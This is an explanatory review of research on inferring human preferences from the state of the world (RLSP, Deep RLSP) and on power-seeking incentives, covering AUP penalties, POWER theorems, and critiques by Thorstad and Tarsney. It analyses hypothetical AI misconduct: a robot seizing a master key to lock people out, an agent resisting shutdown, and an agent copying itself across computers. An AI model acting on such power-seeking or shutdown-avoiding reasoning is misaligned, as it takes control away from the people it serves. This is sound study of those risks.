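The algorithm treats the robot's arrival as the end of Alice's plan, although she will go on living in the house. If the robot arrives the day before she moves out, the algorithm might infer that she likes having boxes in her living room. Shah has acknowledged that he and his colleagues had no good reason for this assumption, which came with the model of human behaviour they adapted.

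### The vase room, the toy train and the far-away vase

Shah and colleagues tested RLSP in gridworlds where the specified reward left out something that Alice cared about. They compared it with three other methods:

- following the specified reward alone
- penalizing any deviation from the features of s₀
- relative reachability with a no-op baseline, ignoring how long it takes to reach each state.

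Shah and colleagues adjusted the balance between the task and the other term separately for each method, and measured how much of the true reward the robot earned. They cite Turner's 2018 post but did not include his method, AUP, among the baselines, so their results do not directly compare it with the methods they tested.

In the vase room, where the task was to reach the purple door, RLSP inferred a negative weight on broken vases, and the robot went around the vase. It also inferred a small positive weight on carpets, because most of Alice's possible routes to her own door crossed them. Relative reachability and the penalty on deviations also protected the vase.

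The toy train environment tested whether each method could distinguish the robot's effects from changes that would have happened anyway. The train ran around a track and broke if the robot stepped on it. The deviation penalty made the robot break the train immediately, because this kept the train's position the same. RLSP gave the train's position no weight because it did not help explain s₀, but it gave broken trains a negative weight, so the robot avoided the train. The robot also avoided the train under relative reachability, because a broken train could never run again.

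In the last of these rooms, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her destination, but directly on the robot's path. RLSP inferred almost nothing about the vase, and the robot broke it.

| Method | Vase room | Toy train | Far-away vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Penalty on deviations | Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds |
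| Relative reachability | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| RLSP, earlier state known | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

Relative reachability did better than RLSP on these three tests, but RLSP did better on others where the robot had to pick apples or supply a battery even though the specified reward did not mention these tasks.

The likelihood explains the failure with the far-away vase. Alice would have left the vase whole whether she loved it, hated it or had never noticed it. s₀ is therefore equally likely under every weight, so the gradient is almost zero and the estimate stays near the centre of the prior. A penalty on lost abilities still applies because it does not depend on Alice's past.

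A uniform prior over the earlier state fixes this failure. The robot considers every possible starting point instead of assuming that Alice started in the corner. If she had started at the purple door, her shortest route to the black door would have gone through the vase, so the intact vase is some evidence that she avoided it.

Even weak evidence can be enough to make the robot avoid the vase. Suppose one in ten of the possible starting points would have given Alice a single choice between walking through the vase and around it. With the same Gaussian prior as before, the estimated weight is only about −0.23. But the shortcut is worth only 0.008, so with λ = 1 the robot takes the detour.

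In this case, the robot behaved better when it knew less about the past, because it considered a greater variety of pasts. The uniform prior also removed most of the mistaken preference for carpets. In the ordinary vase room and the toy train room, it made the weight on broken vases less negative, since in many of the added pasts Alice never had a chance to break one. Shah and colleagues concluded that the prior does not need careful design, but warned that this might be true only in their gridworlds.

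The repair works only if at least one plausible past would have taken Alice near the vase. If the vase had stood in an attic she could not enter, a uniform prior over the rooms she used would have made no difference. Lindner and colleagues, including Shah, later wrote that an algorithm *should not* learn anything significant in the case of the far-away vase, because there is so little evidence. That is a reasonable standard for inference, but it does not stop the robot from breaking the vase.

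### When the robot assumes the wrong length of time

The assumed value of T affects how strong a preference the robot infers from what it sees. In the hall example, an intact vase after three crossings gave a weight of about −2.8. If Alice had crossed ten times, the same calculation would give about −6.2, because the vase would be even less likely to have survived by luck.

Shah and colleagues tested wrong values of T with a uniform prior over the earlier state, and performance fell when the assumed time was too short. If a robot thinks Alice has taken only one or two actions, many goals could explain them, so it remains uncertain about what she wants.

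When the assumed time was too long, the robot still correctly inferred what it should not do. It became worse at inferring tasks, since someone who has picked only two apples in 100 steps does not seem to care much about apples. In tests where the assumed time was badly wrong, the robot generally did about as well as if it had followed the specified reward alone.

The errors might be more serious outside a gridworld, because people make plans that last months or years, and a robot that considers only the last part of a plan could misread it. Shah and colleagues did not know whether this would lead the robot to infer bad rewards, and left the question to future research.

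### Simulating the past with neural networks

Lindner and colleagues tried to make the method work in larger environments. Their algorithm, Deep RLSP, samples possible pasts instead of summing over all of them. It works backwards from s₀ by alternating between an inverse policy, which predicts the action that led to a state, and an inverse dynamics model, which predicts the state before that action.

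It then simulates forwards from the earlier state, using the policy that suits the current reward estimate. The gradient is the difference between the average feature totals of the backward and forward runs. Suppose that, under the current estimate, Alice wants to break the vase. The vase will break in the forward runs, but the backward runs start from an intact vase and cannot contain a broken one, so the weight on broken vases falls.

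A neural network also replaced the hand-coded features. It learned to encode each state as 30 numbers from which another network could reconstruct the state. The reward was still a weighted sum of the features, because a single state contains too little information to determine both the features and their weights.

Lindner and colleagues tested Deep RLSP on simulated robots: a cart balancing a pole, a two-legged "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. They trained an agent on the true reward, took between 1 and 50 states from its behaviour, and gave Deep RLSP only those states. They then trained a new agent on the inferred reward and scored it on the true reward. For comparison, they trained agents with a reward for similarity to the average features of the given states. They also compared Deep RLSP with GAIL, an imitation method that was given the first agent's actions and the states that followed,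 in addition to the sampled states.

| Task | Trained on true reward | Deep RLSP, 1 state | Deep RLSP, 10 states | Average features, 10 states | GAIL, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing pole | 1,000 | 303 | 335 | 3 | 1,000 |
| Cheetah running forward | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,917 | 6,245 | −296 |
| Cheetah running backward | 13,361 | 5,730 | 7,917 | 12,829 | −283 |
| Hopper, penalized for falling | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,998 | 3,103 | 784 |

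The scores are averages over three runs. The pole-balancing score of 303 has a standard error of 299, which is what one good run and two failures would produce. For this task, Lindner and colleagues also had to add examples from an expert, because random behaviour never produced a balanced pole for the networks to learn from.

Average features did much better at running backward than the full method, which simulates the past, probably because one picture of a running cheetah already specifies most of the task. The full method was more useful for unusual skills. From a single state, it learned to balance the cheetah on its front leg, though the cheetah sometimes fell over. A jump was harder to learn, and the result closely matched the original only with 50 states.

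The method still needed a simulator that correctly predicted the effects of actions. Errors in the backward models built up, so Lindner and colleagues simulated at most 10 steps into the past, and found that 30 steps gave worse results. They also found that the rewards inferred for balancing and jumping led to good behaviour when an agent optimized them lightly, but that the cheetah tended to fall or do forward flips when they were optimized harder. This counts against any plan to give such a reward to a much more capable agent.

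Deep RLSP also reproduced RLSP's good behaviour in the gridworlds, but only with the original hand-coded features. To combine the specified and inferred rewards, Lindner and colleagues increased the weight on the inferred reward until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew the specified reward alone produced bad behaviour, which a designer usually wouldn't know.

### Recent work on shelves and source code

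Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have continued to infer preferences from what people leave behind, usually with more evidence than a single state and without simulating the past. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) asked 72 people to arrange household objects in virtual pantries, fridges and other storage spaces, then removed some of the objects and tested whether various systems could put them back where each person had placed them.

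ConSOR, a system that used only the objects still in place, was right 37% of the time. ContextSortLM, which also used earlier arrangements by the same person, was right 59% of the time. This suggests that much of a person's taste can't be inferred from a single state, but the systems differed in more than the arrangements they used. ContextSortLM relied on the general knowledge of a large language model, while ConSOR was a smaller network trained on the researchers' own examples. People were also inconsistent, and many objects had more than one acceptable place.

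*Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four considerations behind such arrangements: spatial practicality, habitual convenience, semantic coherence and commonsense appropriateness. Measures of these could serve as features in a reward function. People could check them more easily than the 30 numbers in Deep RLSP, but a designer would again have to decide in advance what might matter.

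Source code is another environment that people have shaped to their liking. *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* (He, Zhang et al., 2026) presents RepoNorm, a system that looks for unwritten conventions in a software project and passes them on to an AI programmer. In Jinja, a Python library for templates, several functions return a special "undefined" value when they receive an empty list. RepoNorm's initial hypothesis was that every function that turns a list into a single value should do this. It then found exceptions, such as the sum function, which returns zero, and narrowed the rule to functions that pick an item from the list.

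RepoNorm also checks whether similar pieces of code are independent evidence. For example, two Jinja functions behave alike because they share a helper, so their agreement does not show that programmers made the same choice twice. RLSP handles the corresponding problem by simulating what Alice must have done. RepoNorm instead uses a language model, searches for counterexamples and sometimes checks the project's history.

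He and colleagues tested RepoNorm on 121 programming tasks with three language models. Without it, the models followed between 43% and 52% of the conventions that the task descriptions left out, and with it they followed between 50% and 61%. Finding a project's conventions in advance therefore helps an agent with what its instructions omit. But RepoNorm also collects rules from written guides, and the results do not show how much of the improvement comes from inferring conventions from the code itself.

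## Would inferred preferences stop an agent from acquiring resources?

Shah and colleagues did not test whether RLSP restrains power-seeking, and their gridworlds have no master key, bank account or off-switch. Any answer has to rest on how the algorithm works and on two experiments in which the robot handled a useful resource, apples in one and batteries in the other. In both, the inferred reward led the robot to take more of the resource.

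### Apples and batteries

In the apple environment, apples grew on three trees and Alice collected them in a basket. The basket was empty when she started and contained two apples when the robot arrived. The specified reward was zero everywhere, so the robot had to infer any task from the state. The features were the numbers of apples in baskets and on trees, the robot's location, and whether it was carrying an apple.

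RLSP gave apples in baskets a positive weight, apples on trees a negative weight and carrying an apple a small positive weight. Shah and colleagues considered some of these weights spurious, but the robot harvested apples as intended. Under the penalty on deviations it stood still, because its total reward could never rise above zero. With a uniform prior over the earlier state, RLSP inferred a weaker preference for apples, since one or two might already have been in the basket when Alice started, but the robot still harvested apples.

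The battery environment reuses the toy train, without the vases and carpets, and the robot can no longer break the train. The train stops if it runs for 10 steps without a new battery. Alice began with two batteries, which can't be replenished, and had one left when the robot arrived. The true reward gives points for a running train and for being at the purple door. The specified reward includes both in the easy version, but only the door in the hard version.

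| Method | Apples | Batteries, easy | Batteries, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified reward only | Fails | Succeeds | Fails |
| Penalty on deviations | Fails | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Fails |
| Relative reachability | Fails | Succeeds if the penalty is small | Fails |
| RLSP | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

RLSP inferred from the missing battery and the running train that Alice wanted the train to run and did not want batteries. The final state barely distinguishes these two preferences. The robot picked up the last battery, delivered it to the train and otherwise stayed at the purple door. RLSP did worse when Shah and colleagues ran it on the assumption that Alice had been acting for 100 steps, because she would have had to wait until the 98th step to supply the battery, and hardly any reward function explains that delay.

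Both penalties counted taking the battery as a side effect, so they restrained the robot from taking a resource. But they were based on a loss to the environment, not on a gain in power.

### What people store and what they use up

When people have stockpiled something, RLSP tends to give a positive weight to having it, as it did with the apples. The reward is a weighted sum of features, so the hundredth apple in the basket adds as much as the third. Alice may have wanted six apples for a pie, but the algorithm can represent that limit only if the designer has supplied a feature such as "the basket holds at least six apples".

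People also accumulate many of the things that instrumental convergence predicts an agent would want. Alice's house may contain savings, tools, spare fuel and keys to other buildings. She put effort into getting them, so a robot that infers preferences from effort could conclude that she likes having such things and that it should get more. The inferred reward would then encourage resource acquisition, which AUP would penalize.

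When people have used something up, the inferred reward may favour whatever they used it for. In the battery environment, it favoured a running train. It also put a negative weight on batteries, which is harder to defend because Alice presumably had nothing against them and might have been keeping the last one for a torch. That weight makes using the last battery look like an improvement in itself. It would also discourage the robot from hoarding batteries, but the train needs a new one every 10 steps. If the robot could order more, the positive weight on a running train might give it a reason to get money to buy them.

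### Wanting a resource as an end or as a means

A stockpile does not reveal whether people want the resource for itself or for something else. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that even a slight confusion between the two can be disastrous. They consider a learned reward that mixes the true reward of a state with its value, meaning the rewards that people expect to follow from it:

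learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

The number β measures the degree of confusion. When β is 0, the learned reward is correct, and when β is 1, the learned reward treats every useful state as good in itself.

Their example has three states: a common state, a means, and an end. The agent earns nothing in the common state, loses 1 point per step in the means state, and earns a large reward, M, in the end state. At each step in the common state, it has only a small chance of reaching the means. From the means, it can stay or move on to the end, which returns it to the common state.

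Suppose M is 100 and the chance of reaching the means is 1 in 100. An agent that always moves on earns an average of about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means 5 points instead of −1. Under the learned reward, staying at the means earns 5 per step, while moving on earns about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true average is −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed minimum degree of confusion leads to this result if M is large enough and the chance is small enough.

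A store of fuel could fit this pattern. Storing fuel costs money, occasions to use it are rare, and an agent can keep storing it indefinitely. If the learned reward gave even modest credit for having fuel, the agent might keep paying for storage and never burn any. Marklund and colleagues cite a similar failure in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key but stayed on the top rung indefinitely because the learned reward gave credit for being there.

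They also describe how this mistake could keep an agent switched on. If people want the agent to shut down and it learns a reward for steps towards shutdown, it may earn the most reward by repeating those steps without ever finishing. It would then be resisting shutdown even though it didn't need to stay on for any further goal.

Marklund and colleagues analyse algorithms that learn from people's comparisons of two short sequences of events, and their theorem about slight confusion covers only the three-state example. RLSP avoids the error they describe because it models Alice as planning ahead, but only as far as the robot's arrival. If Alice was saving the apples for tomorrow's pie, RLSP must infer that she wanted the full basket for its own sake. Assuming a longer past would not fix this, because her modelled plan would still end when the robot arrives.

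### What people leave alone

Inferred preferences are most likely to restrain the robot when Alice has left a resource alone. They can do so only if she could have taken it and at least one feature records whether she did.

As an illustration, suppose that Alice passed the master key T times. Each time, she could take it for good or leave it on its hook. Let θ be the weight on taking the key. She makes each choice independently and leaves the key with probability

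p(leave) = 1 / (1 + e^θ)

If she has no preference, θ is 0 and the probability is one half. Suppose also that the robot starts with a standard normal prior on θ, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the robot finds the key still on its hook, the most probable θ is the one that maximizes

−T ln(1 + e^θ) − θ²/2

The left-hand term favors values that explain why Alice never took the key, and the right-hand term penalizes extreme values. With the earlier numbers, the key adds 0.091 to the task reward. Let λ be the multiplier on the task reward. If the inferred weight θ counts once, the robot takes the key when λ × 0.091 exceeds the size of θ.

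| Times Alice left the key (T) | Most probable θ | Robot takes the key if λ is above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.40 | 4.4 |
| 10 | −1.63 | 18 |
| 100 | −3.36 | 37 |

With λ at 1, the robot would leave the key after a single refusal by Alice. But if the key were worth 2 points to its task, the robot would still take it after ten refusals. Going from ten refusals to a hundred only roughly doubles the weight. The weight also depends on the prior. With the wider prior from the hall example, which had a standard deviation of 3, ten refusals would give a weight of about −3.3.

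The restraint is weaker if Alice had another reason to leave the key. Suppose the effort of taking it would have lost her 2 points each time. Ten refusals then give a weight of only about −0.66, because the effort explains most of what she did.

It is also weaker if she could have put the key back. A key that she borrowed every day and returned looks the same as one that she never touched. If she chose again at each step whether to have the key, the final state would show only her last choice, and the weight would be −0.40 no matter how long she had lived there. A broken vase stays broken, so an intact one is evidence about her whole stay. People can often return a tool or give up access to a room, so RLSP has less to learn from in those cases. In the earlier AUP example, the penalty for taking the key depended on what the key let the robot do, not on Alice's habits.

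If no feature records the resource, the algorithm cannot give it a weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) includes a theorem about such omissions. Suppose a system optimizes a substitute measure of what people want, which covers only some of the relevant attributes and always rises when one of those increases. If the optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. For example, if a robot's features include clean floors but not the electricity left for the rest of the house, and electricity helps it clean, it has no reason to leave any for Alice.

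### Why the incentive remains

The sum of the inferred reward and the task reward is an ordinary reward function. The robot therefore has a reason to seek whatever would help it collect more reward, including money, access and computing capacity. A negative weight on one resource discourages the robot from acquiring it, but doesn't affect the incentive to seek others.

In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) express this point as two theorems. They divide the world into regions and add up how much an agent values the final state of each one. The agent can collect resources in one region and spend them in another. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region and can collect resources there without permanently using up any of its own. If those resources let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, every optimal strategy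 takes some action in that region that produces resources.

The theorem also holds for an agent that cares somewhat about the region. By changing the region, the agent can lose at most the difference between the values it assigns to the region's best and worst states. If the resources are worth more than this elsewhere, every optimal strategy still collects some. In the key example, the loss is 1.63 after ten refusals, so a gain of 2 points outweighs it.

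Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a universe made of bits, each of which is 0, 1 or burned out. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy, and spend a unit to change a 0 to a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, but gives some regions more weight than others. If it gives a region no weight and there are enough 0s elsewhere, it burns all of the region's bits, or all but one. If it gives the region some weight, it still leaves at most one 0 there and changes or burns the rest. Either way, people who lived there and liked the original pattern would lose it.

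These theorems assume an agent that finds the best possible strategy, but Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that practical systems must rely on approximations. Their agent also places no value on the original pattern, whereas RLSP assumes that people have arranged things to suit themselves.

### The preference for the status quo

In his doctoral dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, Shah calls the inferred reward's tendency to favor the state Alice left a "status quo bias". If the key is on its hook when the robot arrives, this bias may give the robot a reason to leave it there.

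This bias does restrain the robot, but the restraint depends on the evidence for each feature. If Alice never had a chance to take the key, the inferred weight is zero and the key's location doesn't affect the robot's reward. The bias can also fail when Alice was partway through a task. The apple robot did not preserve a basket of two apples, because the inferred reward was higher for a fuller basket.

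The task reward works against this bias. A designer in a real house would have no true reward to score the results, and might raise λ until the robot did useful work. That would also make the robot more willing to take the key.

A preference for the status quo can even give a robot a reason to gain power, because more control lets it protect what is already there. Suppose the inferred reward subtracts 1 point per step for a broken vase, and visitors have a 1 in 100 chance of breaking the vase at each step. With a discount factor of 0.996, the robot would expect to lose about 178 points if it did nothing. It could prevent this by taking the master key and locking everyone out of the room. Even if the reward also subtracted 1.63 points for each step the robot had the key, it could lock the door and return the key within a few steps, losing far fewer than 178 points. Alice would then have to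 fetch the key to get into the room.

### Traces of ownership

People also leave signs of who may use what, such as locks, fences and names on lunchboxes. These take effort to put in place, and RLSP can use the results of effort as evidence of a preference. The robot could therefore infer more from a locked study than from a key that Alice merely left on its hook.

What the robot learns still depends on the features. If the only relevant feature is whether the study door is locked, the robot can satisfy the inferred preference by going in and locking the door behind it. To learn that it should stay out, it would need a feature for who is inside or who has permission to enter.

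The robot must also distinguish what Alice wants to do herself from what she wants the robot to do. In the apple environment, RLSP inferred a small positive weight on carrying apples, presumably because Alice had carried some to the basket. The robot then applied that weight to its own behaviour. This was harmless with apples, but if Alice usually carries her bank card, a feature that recorded only whether someone was carrying it would give the robot a reason to carry it too. Lindner and Shah point out in their AIhub article that the "human" and the "robot" in the Deep RLSP experiments were the same simulated body, so the robot could copy the inferred behaviour. They leave open how a different robot should use preferences learned from one or more people.

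Alice's house may also be a poor place to learn about ownership, because everything in it belongs to her. She can take any coin or key without asking, so her behaviour reveals little about what a guest or a robot may take. A shared office would provide better evidence, because people there regularly leave one another's things alone. But RLSP models a single person, so it would have to treat an untouched lunchbox as evidence that this person doesn't want the lunch, not that it belongs to someone else.

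### If the inferred reward were accurate

A defender of inferred preferences could reply that a good enough reward needs no separate penalty for gaining power. If the reward included everything that Alice cared about, the robot would use the battery when she wanted the train to run and leave the key when she wanted to keep control of it. A general penalty might then do harm, as both penalties did in the hard battery test. Benson-Tilsen and Soares list two ways to avoid dangerous behaviour. One is to give the agent a goal with the right incentives towards the places where people live, and the other is not to build powerful autonomous agents that maximize a goal.

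The reply is correct about a perfect reward. But designers use these methods because they expect to leave things out of the reward, and a single state can reveal only some of what is missing. RLSP also produces a single best estimate of the weights, so the robot plans the same way whether a weight of zero rests on strong evidence or on none.

Keeping track of the uncertainty would help. In Shah's dissertation, the robot tries to maximize a reward function that only the human knows. It forms an initial belief about that function from the state of the world, then updates it as it interacts with her. Shah and colleagues had already described a version of RLSP that estimates a range of possible weights by random sampling. It was slower and noisier than the main algorithm, and they used only the average of the range in their experiments. They suggested that future robots could use the full range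 to avoid risks or to ask Alice about features they were still unsure about.

Under the standard normal prior on the key's weight, the most probable weight with no evidence is 0, but there is a 5% chance that the true weight is below −1.64. A robot that planned for this possibility would treat the key almost exactly as if it had seen Alice refuse it ten times. It would be just as wary of every other untested option, including ones that she would welcome, so it would need to be able to ask her.

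### Options people never had

A capable agent may have options that no person has ever had, such as copying itself onto a thousand computers or reading every document in an office overnight. Alice could not have done these things, so the state she left contains no direct evidence about whether she would want them done. In the take-or-leave calculation, T is 0, so the weight stays at zero and the robot goes ahead if there is any benefit to the task.

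Considering other places where Alice might have started solved the problem of the far-away vase, but it doesn't help here because she couldn't have copied herself from any starting point. AUP would still penalize the robot if the copies made it better able to achieve its auxiliary goals.

Inferred preferences can apply to new options if these share features with old ones. Suppose a feature counts the computers under one party's control, and Alice has turned down ten chances to acquire another. With a weight of −1.63 per computer, a thousand copies would lower the robot's score by 1,630 points, which is a strong deterrent. But this works only if the designer thinks of the feature beforehand and Alice tends to turn computers down. If she had bought one all ten times, the same calculation would give a weight of +1.63, and the robot would gain 1,630 points by taking over a thousand machines.

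## Do the theorems about power-seeking support the penalty?

A penalty on power is worth having only if agents would otherwise seek power. Turner set out to study that incentive while working on AUP. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) proves several theorems about it. The theorems are about agents that maximize ordinary rewards, not about AUP, but their measure of power also gives a lower bound on the AUP penalty.

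### A formula for power

Turner and colleagues start from an agent's optimal value, averaged over many goals, and correct this average in two ways. They subtract the reward for the current state, because the agent can no longer do anything about being there. They also rescale the result, which would otherwise grow without limit as the discount factor approached 1:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V_R(s) − R(s)]

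V_R(s) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R, and E is the average over a chosen distribution of reward functions.

Suppose the robot stands in a hall and can step into any of k rooms, each with a door that locks behind it for good. Every state has an independent random reward between 0 and 1. The robot chooses the room with the highest reward, M, and collects M at every later step:

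V_R(hall) − R(hall) = γM + γ²M + γ³M + … = γM/(1 − γ)

Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ leaves M, so the hall's POWER is the average of the highest of k random numbers, which is k/(k + 1). This is 1/2 with one room, 2/3 with two, and 3/4 with three.

The result depends on the distribution of goals. If every goal in it rewarded only being switched off, a robot that was switched off would have the greatest possible POWER. The formula also assumes that the agent can find the best policy. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of ticket would win the lottery, but nobody would say that a person buying a ticket has the power to win. They offer a variant that uses the best policy the agent knows, so the agent's POWER rises as it learns.

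### Why most reward functions favour more options

Suppose the robot can go left into a cupboard, where Alice will switch it off permanently, or right into a hall with three rooms like those above. The cupboard and the three rooms have rewards of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in some order, and the robot maximizes its long-run average reward. The cupboard has the highest reward in 6 of the 24 possible orders, so going right is optimal in the other 18.

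Turner and colleagues define "most reward functions" by this kind of count, taken over every way of reassigning a function's rewards among the states. Most reward functions favour going right if, for every reward function, at least as many reassignments strictly favour right as strictly favour left. They compare this to a vote with one ballot per reassignment.

The proof pairs each vote for left with a different vote for right that cancels it. If some order of rewards makes the cupboard best, swapping the rewards of the cupboard and the first room makes it best to go right. The other two rooms can only add votes for right. The proof requires the options on the right to contain a copy of the options on the left, which means that swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns each left-hand option into a right-hand one.

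How closely the options must match depends on how the agent weighs future reward. A theorem that covers every discount factor requires the copy to match step by step and the agent to have no other way of reaching either set of states. Under these conditions, the action that keeps more options open tends to be optimal and to lead to more POWER. If the agent cares only about its long-run average reward, the route does not matter, and it is enough that the larger set of final destinations contains a copy of the smaller one and that the sets do not overlap with other destinations.

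The long-run version implies that if an agent can end up in any of at least three permanent states, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a given one. Researchers often represent shutdown as a single permanent state, so agents with most reward functions would avoid it. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, where moving towards a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while other moves leave thousands of possible futures open. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few resemble the game's real score.

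An action can lead to more POWER without being the best choice for most goals. In another example, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. With random rewards, going north is optimal for only a third of goals, because for the rest it is a detour. POWER depends on an agent's average gain across goals, so a large gain for a few goals can outweigh a small loss for many.

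The theorems cover exactly optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others. They write that they do not yet understand when a POWER-seeking agent would take power from others.

### A lower limit on the AUP penalty

POWER and the AUP penalty both depend on how well an agent could achieve a range of goals, and a short derivation connects them. Assume each auxiliary reward depends only on the state, and define the average penalty as the penalty divided by the number of auxiliary goals.

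1. For each goal, the reward for the current state is the same whether the agent acts or does nothing, so it cancels. The difference in Q-values is γ times the difference in the expected optimal value of the next state.
2. AUP averages the sizes of these differences. That average is at least the size of the average difference, in which gains and losses can cancel out. The average penalty is therefore at least γ times the change in average optimal value.
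3. By the definition of POWER, average optimal value equals the average reward for the state plus γ/(1 − γ) times POWER. If the rewards for all states come independently from one distribution, the average reward is the same everywhere and cancels too.

The result is

average penalty ≥ (γ²/(1 − γ)) × |change in expected POWER|

where the change is the difference between acting and doing nothing. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* contains a proof of the inequality in step 2, for average optimal value. The form with POWER is derived here, and it needs the extra assumption in step 3.

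Suppose γ is 0.9, doing nothing would leave the robot with one permanent room, and taking the master key would give it a choice of three. Taking the key raises POWER from 1/2 to 3/4, so the average penalty is at least 8.1 × 0.25, or about 2.0. If the three rooms include the original one, the exact average penalty is about 2.1, which is close to this lower bound.

AUP then divides the penalty by the average value after a no-op, here 5. With λ = 0.67, it subtracts at least about 0.27 from the reward for taking the key. As γ approaches 1, the lower bound on the scaled penalty approaches the proportional change in POWER, which is one half in this example.

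No similar inequality holds for inferred preferences, because the robot could gain a great deal of POWER without changing any of the features in RLSP's reward. The clearest formal difference between the two methods is that the attainable utility penalty is guaranteed to respond to changes in average ability, although this guarantee is narrow.

### What the inequality leaves out

The inequality holds for the average over the whole distribution of goals, but a designer uses only a sample. A penalty based on even a few random goals is likely to reflect the gain from the key, but it could still be well below 2.0.

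It also compares one action with one no-op, so it gives no limit on what an agent could gain over a long sequence of actions if the no-op values rose along the way. A theorem in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* shows that, with a discount factor of 1, an agent that can stay where it is cannot expect any action to increase its POWER. Such an agent is perfectly patient, so its POWER already includes everything it could obtain later, such as a key that will remain available. If the no-op keeps the agent where it is, the baseline already includes these possible gains, and every change in POWER that AUP detects is a loss.

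An action can also incur a large penalty without increasing the robot's power. Suppose doing nothing would put the robot permanently in the study, and acting would put it permanently in the kitchen. Its POWER is 1/2 in both cases. Two random rewards between 0 and 1 differ by 1/3 on average, and with γ at 0.9 the average penalty is 9 × 1/3, or 3. This is larger than the penalty for the key. The penalty is large because the robot can never undo the swap. For two states that the agent can move between in one step, the thesis proves that the average difference in optimal value is less than 1.

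### An incentive is not a remedy

The theorems of Turner and colleagues address only whether agents have an incentive to seek power, not whether the AUP penalty removes it. The inequality gives the size of the penalty, but not whether it exceeds what the agent stands to gain.

The penalty reflects what the key adds for an average goal, but the key may add far more for the robot's own goal. Suppose the robot's primary reward is 1 per step in one of the newly opened rooms and 0 elsewhere. With γ at 0.9, the key is worth 8.1 to the robot, while the penalty is about 0.29 at the default λ. Ignoring any penalties for later steps, the designer would have to raise λ to about 19 to stop the robot. The robot would then lose 19 points for ending an episode.

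No power-seeking theorem specifies what λ should be. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) notes that the original AUP has no principled way of choosing λ to meet a safety target, and no formal guarantee about how often the agent will violate that target.

The theorems do not show that the penalty would fail, either. They show that most random reassignments of rewards favour power, but the reward an AUP agent maximizes is not random. It includes a penalty, calculated from the environment, that is meant to discourage changes in the agent's ability.

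### Whether the theorems establish a danger

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI agents threaten humanity. He accepts that power would help with many goals, but the argument for catastrophe depends on the much stronger claim that agents would pursue power until they had permanently disempowered humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, for example, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare.

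His first objection is that the theorems are mostly about shutdown. They may show that an agent that already wants to disempower people would resist being switched off, but not that agents are likely to have that goal. An agent can also seek POWER in order to save whales or help people, since the definition covers any goal.

If he is right, the theorems give little support to the catastrophic convergence conjecture, on which Turner's argument for AUP rests. The inequality is unaffected, because it holds whatever goals agents have. A designer could still use the penalty as a precaution, but the penalty would be harder to justify if it made the agent much less useful.

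Thorstad also doubts that the threat would last. Suppose designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland were big enough, the theorems would imply that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could easily remove the threat. If a sophisticated agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, then counting states is a poor way to predict what it will do, including whether it will avoid shutdown. AUP with a separate random reward for every state would have the same flaw, since a thousand dream states would have a POWER of about 0.999.

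Thorstad also objects to any argument based on what an agent would do if its rewards were reassigned among outcomes. Take an agent that gives shutdown a value of 3 and everything else a value between 0 and 2. Most reassignments of these numbers would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The others matter only if its training could easily have produced them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he does not think he lacks the reverse preferences merely by luck. In his earlier paper, he complained that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers, so they show at most that designers should exercise some judgment.

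Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They note that their count weights every reassignment equally, although some are more likely than others, and that designers usually try to write a good reward function. They reply that it may still be hard to write one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. That may be true, but the theorems do not address how hard it is to design a reward function.

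Thorstad also gives only limited evidence that design will be easier than this. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research if its only aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. A good answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of how a model would behave as an agent with a task to finish.

### When more power is hard to define

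Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the claim that Thorstad attacks. He thinks the reinforcement learning theorems depend too much on particular assumptions about goals and environments, such as rewards that add up over time. In his own model, an agent has a utility for each final outcome, and each choice gives it access to a set of lotteries (probability distributions over outcomes).

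If one choice offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random utilities is more likely to take the first. If the larger set of lotteries extends the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set, because it can then do a little better whatever it wants. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing capacity might expand an agent's options in this way, though he admits that this idealizes a good deal. His argument is closer to one about resource acquisition than anything Turner and colleagues prove.

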